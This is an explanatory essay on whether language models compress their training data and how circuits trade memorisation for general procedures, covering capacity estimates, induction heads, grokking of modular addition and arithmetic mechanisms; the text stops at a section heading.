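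A sender can use a language model to encode text as a compressed message, which a receiver decodes with the same model. The message supplies whatever the model failed to predict, so the receiver can't reconstruct the text exactly without it. People who call a language model a compression of its training data usually mean the weights alone, without the message. They may mean that the weights hold a lossy copy of the text, that the network discards whatever doesn't help it predict, or that it has found a short description of whatever produced the text. The equivalence of prediction and compression doesn't establish any of these claims, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

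### A lossy copy of the text

If the weights hold a copy of the training text, it should be possible to measure how much of it they hold. The difficulty is that a model can produce a passage without having stored it. A model that completes "2 to the power of 100 is" correctly may have memorised the line or may have done the sum. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a reference model, which stands for what anyone could know about text of this kind. The amount that a model has memorised about a passage $x$ is the number of bits it saves over the reference:

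$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{P_{\text{model}}(x),\, P_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

If the reference needs 200 bits for a passage and the model needs 150, the model has memorised 50 bits.

Morris and colleagues measured the most a network can memorise by training small GPT-style models, with up to 20 million parameters, on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or exactly 704 bits of information. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

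Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model, and found at least 2.00 bits per parameter in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of closed models, puts the usual range at 2 to 4.

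In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). When they counted every parameter, the networks' capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to an earlier estimate for made-up biographies. The width a network needed to learn all the facts grew only with the logarithm of their number. This doesn't overturn the earlier estimates, because each new entity also adds its own starting vector, and these vectors made up 99 per cent of the parameters in the largest case.

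Even the highest of these numbers is tiny compared with a modern training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. This extrapolates a long way from small models and random data, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds before the weights could hold even one bit per token.

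Experiments with real text support the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages after removing all duplicates, gave them the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. Models trained on very small sets could do this for every passage. As the training sets grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate on passages the models had never seen, so the models were predicting the continuations they still got right, not remembering them. Real training sets do contain duplicates, and models retain more of what they see repeatedly. Basareh and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models store about 2 bits per parameter when they see each fact 1,000 times and about 1 bit when they see it 100 times. A model can therefore reproduce a much-repeated speech word for word while retaining almost nothing of an ordinary web page.

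This counts against the idea that a model keeps a blurred copy of every page, but only partly against Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. The reference model has also learned facts that appear on a thousand pages, so this measure classes them as generalisation, not memorisation. Chiang's claim that ChatGPT keeps much of the web's information but loses the wording could still be true of such facts.

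### Discarding what does not help prediction

An MP3 file is small because it leaves out sounds that people can't hear. In the essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin suggests that next-token prediction determines what is worth keeping in a language model, just as human hearing does for an MP3. In *Learning is Forgetting*, the paper that the essay accompanies, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tried to show this happening during training.

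They used a theory called the information bottleneck. Let $X$ be the text a model has read so far, $Y$ the text that follows, and $Z$ the model's internal activity. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits that the activity reveals about the input, and $I(Y;Z)$ is the number it reveals about what comes next. An ideal compression makes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

as small as possible, where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the future is worth. The theory predicts that a network will first gain information about the output and then, as its error stops falling, shed information about the input.

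Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through snapshots from different points in the training of OLMo 2, an open family of models. They recorded the direction of each activity vector relative to a set of random directions. To calculate the mutual information between directions and tokens, they measured how varied the directions were overall and subtracted how varied they were when the tokens were the same. They scored each model by its "optimality", $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, which is the information the activity ($Z$) carries about the output ($Y$) divided by the information it carries about the input ($X$). The score approaches 1 when all the information kept about the input is also information about the output.

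The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters went through both predicted phases. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from optimal compression. Across 47 open models, how close a model came to optimal compression correlated with its average score on six benchmarks (r = 0.52), while the amount of information it held about the output alone did not (r = 0.08). The amount of information it held about which of two answers people prefer correlated more strongly (r = 0.76). So the kind of information a model keeps seems to matter at least as much as how efficiently the model compresses it.

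This is decent evidence that larger models lose input information they don't need. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that language models are best understood as lossy compression, for a few reasons:

- The study measures how the network's activity compresses the text in front of it. It doesn't measure how the weights compress the training set, although the changes in activity come from changes in the weights.
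- Longer contexts rarely repeat, so the estimates cover at most four tokens of context. When the researchers took more context into account, information about the output fell along with information about the input, which isn't quite what the theory describes. They suspect that the two are hard to separate in running text, where each token is first an output and then an input.
- Their ideal is a simplified bound, looser than the true one.
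- The link to benchmarks is a correlation. Nobody has made a model more optimal and watched its scores rise, and Conklin and colleagues note earlier work on simpler networks in which generalisation didn't require compression.

### A short description of the source

The most ambitious claim is that a model which compresses text well has found the rules that produced it. Information theorists make this precise with a two-part description. If $M$ is a model and $D$ the data, the total length is

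$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

the bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. The best model is the one with the shortest total. Kepler's three laws do well on planetary positions because they are short and leave little to correct.

Networks can take advantage of rules in this way. Basareh and colleagues made the facts in some of their datasets depend on one another, so that if A was B's sibling, B was also A's. For datasets of 360 facts or more, smaller networks could memorise these related facts than could memorise the same number of random facts. This difference appeared only after an extensive search over training settings. With the more limited tuning of earlier studies, the related facts needed just as large a network as the random ones. The best-known example of a network replacing stored answers with a general circuit also comes from a small network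 trained on an artificial task, modular addition.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass. For another, it was a different formula that also made no physical sense. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every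 time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics. Their experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a usable grasp of the underlying law, but it can't rule out that the network contained a compact rule. Kepler predicted orbits very well without any notion of gravitational force, and the simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so a network that had learned something like his ellipses could predict their orbits well and might still fail a test about forces.

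There is a more general reason not to expect a good predictor to contain the shortest description of its source. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the classical theory allows unlimited computing time. They put a time limit $T$ on the two-part description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\},$$

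where $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains only programs that run within the limit. They call the length of the winning program the data's epiplexity, and the remaining term is what still looks random to an observer with that much time.

A limit on computing time changes what counts as structure. A good pseudorandom number generator is a very short program, but no fast program can predict its output, so a realistic learner finds nothing there to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, the limit gives a learner more to learn. A few simple rules decide which squares on a grid are on or off, and a computer with enough time could apply them directly. A learner without that time predicts better by learning the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that move across the grid, and a description of those shapes can be much longer than the rules. A language model could therefore predict text well using a lot of internal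 structure that a concise account of how people write would leave out. Finding complicated structure inside a network doesn't show that the network compresses badly.

### Does compression amount to comprehension?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin held that "comprehension is compression", and Ilya Sutskever, one of the main figures behind today's language models, has made a similar argument about them. His argument, as presented in *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), is that training on next-token prediction pushes a network to compress text, and that a network that keeps compressing better must eventually model the world people write about, because the regularities in text come largely from that world. Sutskever's example is a detective story that is about to name the culprit. Predicting the name reliably requires some grasp of the clues, lies and motives, rather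 than a guess of "the butler" from word statistics.

Queloz and Beckmann accept the objection that a zip program compresses text without understanding what it is about, but they argue that the program is still sensitive to some of the text's structure. It shrinks a file by finding repeated strings and common symbols, which is why Delétang and colleagues could get crude predictions out of gzip.

Queloz and Beckmann make the same point with Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Kepler compressed them into three laws, and a clever stenographer could have compressed them by abbreviating recurring terms. Both methods exploit real patterns, but only Kepler's laws could predict where Venus would be, because they captured patterns in the planets' motion rather than in the notation. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the same data can be compressed using very different structures, so it's always necessary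 to ask which structures the compressor has used. For a language model, the candidates range from word frequencies through grammar to the subject matter itself.

I think this is the right reply to the zip objection, but it gives up most of what Sutskever wanted.

A low prediction error alone doesn't show whether a model has learned about planets or only about sentences that mention planets. Sutskever's argument works only if a network eventually exhausts the shallow patterns in its data and can then improve only by modelling the world. That is plausible for predicting the last page of a detective story, but Vafa's orbit model reached almost perfect accuracy without learning a usable law of gravity.

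Queloz and Beckmann themselves think that understanding a domain means having an internal model of how its parts relate, and that compression is a by-product of having that model. They also think people prize short, principled theories partly because people have to teach theories and show others that the theories can be trusted. Those reasons don't apply to a network trained only to predict, and they expect such a network to end up with "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain.

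### What whole-model measurements leave open

Conklin and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that large distributed systems are hard to understand from their parts alone. They have a point, since no circuit for a single prompt would have shown that the 1-billion-parameter model failed to approach the ideal as the larger models did. But code length depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so it can't distinguish between methods that produce the same probabilities.

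Even when the probabilities differ, the average code length can be almost the same. Suppose a model mishandles a certain kind of sum that accounts for one token in a million, and each mistake lengthens the code by 10 bits. The average rises by 0.00001 bits per token, which nobody would notice, but those mistakes might be the best available clue to how the model adds.

Mutual information takes the network's internal activity into account, but like a probe, it measures only how much that activity reveals, not what later layers do with it.

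Capacity estimates similarly don't show which texts a model has stored, or whether it is reciting when it gives a particular answer. For example, an average of 0.002 bits per token is compatible with a model that has stored a few famous speeches in full and almost nothing specific about most other pages.

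## Do circuits retrieve memorised text or apply general procedures?

When a model completes a sentence correctly, it may have retrieved something it stored during training, or it may have worked out the answer from the prompt using a procedure that would also work on other text. Studies of individual circuits have found clear examples of both.

### Facts, passages and word sequences

In the idealised account of *The Golden Gate Bridge is in*, an MLP layer retrieves "San Francisco" and an attention head carries it to the last word. Experiments on real models broadly support this. Beckmann and Queloz cite intervention studies in which MLP layers added most of the facts about a subject, usually at the subject's position. The MLP layers at *Bridge* can't use the later words *is in*, so they have to add facts that might be useful, and attention heads at later positions select the ones needed to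 complete the sentence.

In 2023, Geva and colleagues tested the transfer by blocking attention from the last position to earlier ones, a few layers at a time. According to Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, these experiments showed that the last position first takes in information from the rest of the sentence, then from the subject. Beckmann and Queloz note that some attention heads retrieve facts themselves, as well as transferring information, through the matrices that compute and write their values.

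The circuit recalls a fact rather than a memorised text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) points out that a model has to store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but doesn't tie it to any particular sentence. The circuit therefore works for many phrasings of a question. It is still far from a general procedure, because storing the location of one bridge doesn't give the model the location of another.

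Recitation is a stricter kind of memory. Merullo and colleagues count a passage as memorised if a model reads 64 tokens of it and then produces the next 48 exactly. They agree with earlier studies that such passages are hard to locate in one place in the network and are probably spread widely across it. But they linked recitation to particular directions in the weights of some layers.

Models also learn how familiar word sequences tend to continue. An n-gram model, an older kind of text predictor, uses only these statistics. After *The best pet is a*, it compares how often *dog* and *cat* came next in its training text. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which language models detected such sequences and learned their statistics. The simplest case is the direct path that Elhage and colleagues described, which uses word-pair statistics. A table of such statistics doesn't help predict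 what follows a sequence that never occurred in training.

### Induction heads

Suppose a model reads the random words *lamp river seven cloud*, then more random words, and then *river* again. Nothing in its training text makes *seven* a likely next word, but *seven* followed *river* the first time. Two attention heads in different layers can use that earlier occurrence to predict *seven*.

1. At *seven*, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before it and copies information about *river* into the stream. The stream at *seven* now carries a mark that amounts to "comes after *river*".
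2. At the second *river*, a head in a later layer produces a query that matches this mark. It therefore attends to *seven*, copies it, and raises its score.

The later head is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. This makes sense because the earlier head has to leave its mark before the induction head can search for it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. They stress that such a head applies the rule $[A][B] \ldots [A] \to [B]$ whatever $A$ and $B$ are, so it can't be a stored table of word statistics. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and one pair of heads covers them all. But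 the head promotes the wrong token when the text doesn't repeat itself, such as when a different word follows *river* the second time.

This is one of the clearest cases of a general procedure found in a language model. It is much less certain how much of a large model's behaviour depends on this procedure.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th because it has more preceding text to learn from. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed in the same short, early period in which in-context learning improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement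 shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Crosbie and Shutova ran ablations on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair (*X H X H*) and "Bar" if they were random. After ten labelled examples, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 91.3 per cent. Ablating the 3 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores cut accuracy to 51.5 per cent, which is close to guessing, while ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers cut it to 79.7 per cent. Crosbie and Shutova also kept the induction heads running but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy was then 58.7 per cent, so most of the drop came from losing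 this attention pattern.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding this output to the model's activity on a prompt without useful examples makes the model do the task anyway. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function-vector scores, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore also damage the function-vector mechanism. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the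 top induction heads still hurt it badly.

The papers disagree partly because they measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on new tasks after ten examples, whereas Olsson and colleagues measured how much prediction improves over a long text. When Yin and Steinhardt used the older measure, they found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap shrank as models grew. The tasks also differ, since spotting a repeated pair of arbitrary letters is close to what an induction head does by definition, while most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks used ordinary words. They also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and they speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

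Even plain copying involves more than the two-head circuit. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads active on a repeated random sequence in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Copying got worse as the distance between the repeats grew, although the copying rule should in principle work at any distance. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) confirmed that ablating the strongest induction head harms copying, but found that ablating the MLP layer next to it did as much harm or more.

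Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of copying in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some heads copy the next token, while others attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. Ablating the word-level heads damaged translation but did not affect verbatim copying. With the token-level heads ablated, Llama-2-7b failed to copy nonsense but could still copy lists of English words. With 32 token-level heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence from Nabokov that it had been asked to repeat. Under the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression meant to do the same thing. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, the model with the least training.

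### Modular addition

Researchers found induction heads in models that had already learned to use them. To watch a network replace memory with a procedure, they studied a much smaller problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so 9 + 5 makes 2. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

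The network soon got every training sum right and nearly every unseen sum wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to almost 100 per cent, a delayed jump known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network treats each number as an angle on a circle, where a full turn is 113 steps of about 3.19 degrees. Adding 55 and 71 means turning 175.2 degrees and then another 226.2, for a total of 401.4 degrees. This ends at the same point as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13, which is the correct answer because dropping a full turn subtracts 113 from 126.

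The network does this with sines and cosines. It uses several circles at once, and each step on the circle with frequency $k$ is $k$ times as long. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the calculation is as follows.

1. The starting vectors for $a$ and $b$ contain $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply and combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, $w_k(a+b)$. They use the angle-addition formulas taught in school. For the cosine, this means multiplying the two cosines together and subtracting the product of the two sines.
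3. The output weights turn the result back by each candidate answer $c$, which gives $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big).$$

If $c$ is correct, the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

One circle would be enough in exact arithmetic but not in a noisy network. With $k = 1$, the wrong answer 14 is 3.19 degrees from the correct answer, 13, and scores 0.998, almost the same as 13. A larger $k$ separates neighbours but brings some distant number close to the right answer. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, and each gives low scores to some wrong answers that another scores highly. The table shows the scores for 55 + 71 with all five weighted equally.

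| Candidate answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 63 | 0.34 | −1.00 | 0.63 | −0.86 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

On the last circle, 63 is practically indistinguishable from 13, but the other four circles reject it.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been adding to the error.

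Nanda and colleagues then applied the same two ablations to snapshots from earlier in training. Keeping only the five frequencies shows how well the general circuit works alone. Removing only those frequencies, and testing on the training sums, shows how much the network still depends on memorised answers. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and hardly used the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the general circuit grew steadily and the network relied on it increasingly for the training sums, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. The network lost its memorised answers only after that, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply as it did so, thousands of passes after the general circuit had begun to form.

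### Why the general circuit wins

The network already had every training sum right, so it isn't obvious why it should change its method. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two circuits that give the same answers with the same confidence can differ in how much weight they need, and training then favours the cheaper one.

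*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a theory with testable predictions. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for every new training sum, while a general circuit handles new sums without storing anything more. The memorising circuit should therefore be more efficient when there are very few sums, with the general circuit becoming more efficient above some critical number. Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one, since otherwise generalisation would not be delayed.

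Varma and colleagues checked how large the weights had to be for each method by training some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough real sums that nearly all of the output came from the general circuit. For a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, and the general ones didn't. The theory also predicts that a network should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few sums. To test this, they further trained networks that had learned the whole table on a small part of it. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero, and changing the strength of the weight decay did not change that size. Nobody had reported this "ungrokking" before, so it supports the theory better than an explanation of already known results would.

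Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking on this task without weight decay or some similar pressure, but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that generalised on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, while the total size of their weights grew. The paper presents this as evidence against the efficiency account. The result shows that networks can generalise without shrinking, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that general circuits need smaller weights to reach the same confidence. Without a penalty, training keeps increasing the weights to make correct answers more confident, whichever circuit produces them. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent (the usual training method) itself slightly favours efficient circuits.

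### From a toy network to a language model

The modular addition network shows that ordinary training can replace a stored table with a procedure. This is evidence against the view that neural networks can only store and blend their training examples. It doesn't show that a language model has made the same change for any particular task, and there are several reasons to expect that language models often haven't.

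The toy network learned one task by passing thousands of times through the same few thousand sums, and its circuit is general only within a fixed set of 113 numbers. Varma and colleagues add that grokking depends on the task having two clearly different solutions, an efficient general one and an inefficient memorised one, with nothing in between. Language involves spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic all at once, and they expect it to produce a wide range of circuits that differ in efficiency and in how fast a model learns them. A model would then have partial rules available at every stage, and might never need to replace them all with one procedure.

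The details of the circuit don't carry over reliably even between toy networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the architecture or the training settings produced different circuits for the same sums. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that other operations, such as modular polynomials, may have no neat formula to find. Theory has made more progress on the simplest case. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains mathematically how the wave-like features arise from random starting weights in a two-layer network. Language models also seem to use several frequencies when they add ordinary numbers, but that alone doesn't mean they run the whole algorithm.

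Researchers discovered induction heads in a toy model and then found them in every large model they examined, but the heads' relative importance changed with model size. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning, while in the larger ones function-vector heads mattered far more.

### Separating memory from shared computation in one language model

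In the toy network, Nanda and colleagues could remove the memorised part because they knew exactly what the general part looked like. Nobody has such a description of a whole language model. Merullo and colleagues found a rougher way to separate the two parts, using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the prediction error rises when the weights change in a given direction.

For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in some weight directions, so a small change in those directions stops the model from reciting the passage correctly. These directions differ from passage to passage, so the loss is nearly flat along them when averaged over a large sample of text. The average loss stays curved in directions that many different inputs rely on. The flat directions should therefore contain most of what the model uses for recitation, and the curved directions most of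 what it uses across many inputs.

To use this, Merullo and colleagues wrote each MLP weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top},$$

where $v_j$ is a direction in the layer's input and $u_i$ a direction in its output. They estimated the average curvature of each component as $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Here $\mu_j$ measures how strongly inputs tend to lie along $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ how sensitive the error is to changes along $u_i$. They kept the most curved components until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public, they did this to two of the weight matrices in each of three late MLP layers.

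The edit cut the model's recitation of a set of memorised training passages from 99.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent. The model also lost most of a separate set of famous quotations, finishing 16.1 per cent correctly. Another method, which learns from examples of what to forget, did nearly as well on the training passages but left 60 per cent of the quotations intact. The flat directions therefore seem to support recitation in general, not just of the passages the researchers used for tuning. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

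Other abilities fell between recitation and full survival.

| Ability | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

We would expect this contrast between the two kinds of factual question if MLP weights store facts and attention heads copy answers from a supplied text. The contrast is also partly built into the experiment, because the edit changed only MLP layers. When the model recalled facts from memory, its accuracy barely fell on common ones, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent on rare ones, such as the head of a company. Facts that appear often enough seem to get support from weights that the model also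 uses for other things.

Surprisingly, arithmetic ended up closer to recitation than to logic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised sums, or many narrow rules about them. Merullo and colleagues warn that it could equally have a precise mechanism for arithmetic in directions it uses for little else. Curvature averaged over a body of text reflects how widely a model uses a part of its weights, so a circuit as general as the one for sums modulo 113 would score low, like a rare memory, if ordinary text seldom required it.

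## Does a model add numbers by an algorithm or by many rules of thumb?

Merullo and colleagues did not establish how their unedited model did arithmetic. Other researchers have examined the neurons that produce sums, and they disagree about what to call the mechanism they found. Most of them studied models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token. These models must produce the whole answer in one forward pass, so they can't write one digit at a time and carry, as a child does.

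### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

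Few of the neurons in those MLP layers mattered. Llama still got the answers right when the researchers kept only 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent, and mean-ablated the rest. They then plotted the activity of these neurons against the two numbers in the problem. Most neurons responded to simple patterns:

- Range rules fire when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain interval. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.
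- Remainder rules fire when a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder on division, for example when the first number is even.
- Pattern rules fire when the digits of a number match a template.
- A few neurons fire when the two numbers are identical, or promote a small set of answers to a division.

A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The researchers defined these types by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

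Each rule raises the scores of the numbers that fit it, but no single rule picks out 158, the answer to 226 − 68. In the table, the rule for 150 to 180 comes from Llama. The other three are illustrative examples of the same types, and every rule adds one point.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 120 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
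| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No other number scores 4, but 158 would tie with 168 and 178 without the rule for 120 to 160. The real network has many more rules of varying strength, so losing one type should reduce accuracy but not to zero. When Nikankin and colleagues knocked out every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It fell less on other problems.

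They also worked out which rules should apply to each problem and removed the neurons that best fitted those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and in snapshots from earlier in training. The researchers had used only the rules to predict which neurons each problem needed, so the drop in accuracy is good evidence that the neurons' labels are right.

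They conclude that the models neither memorise answers nor use a robust algorithm. The case against memorisation is strong, because there are about half a million additions with a total below 1,000, too many for 3,200 neurons to store one each.

The case against an algorithm is weaker. It rests partly on Llama's mistakes, which a true algorithm would not make. But a network could also run a general procedure imprecisely. More neurons applied to the problems Llama got wrong than to the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected to find too few rules applying to the problems it got wrong. In total, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on those problems. An imprecise general procedure would produce errors like this at least as readily as a set of rules that fails to cover some problems.

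### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. The residual stream at a number $a$ roughly fitted the formula

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

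where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the data. The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair works like a dial that completes a turn every $T$ numbers, so the dial with period 10 tracks the last digit and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. One dial together with the steady growth makes a helix, like a spiral staircase that returns to the same side every ten steps but one floor higher.

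To add 36 and 59, the model would turn each dial 36 steps and then 59 more. The dial with period 10 returns to its start every ten steps, so it would end at 5, the last digit of the sum. The dial with period 100 would end at 95. Nanda and colleagues found the same addition of angles in their network for sums modulo 113, but the periods here suit decimal numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activity at that number with the helix formula's approximation of the activity for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21 on average. Patching in the real activity raised it by 8.34, and patching in a polynomial approximation with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09.

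In GPT-J, they could also say roughly where each step happens.

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position.
2. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
3. The MLP layers from 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

This is strong evidence about how the models represent numbers, but weaker evidence about how they add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would combine two helices into one, and they accept that the dials may be one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, the helix fit the models' activity less well than a generic approximation did, so the models probably represent numbers in other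 ways as well.

### Separate digits, or rough size and a last digit

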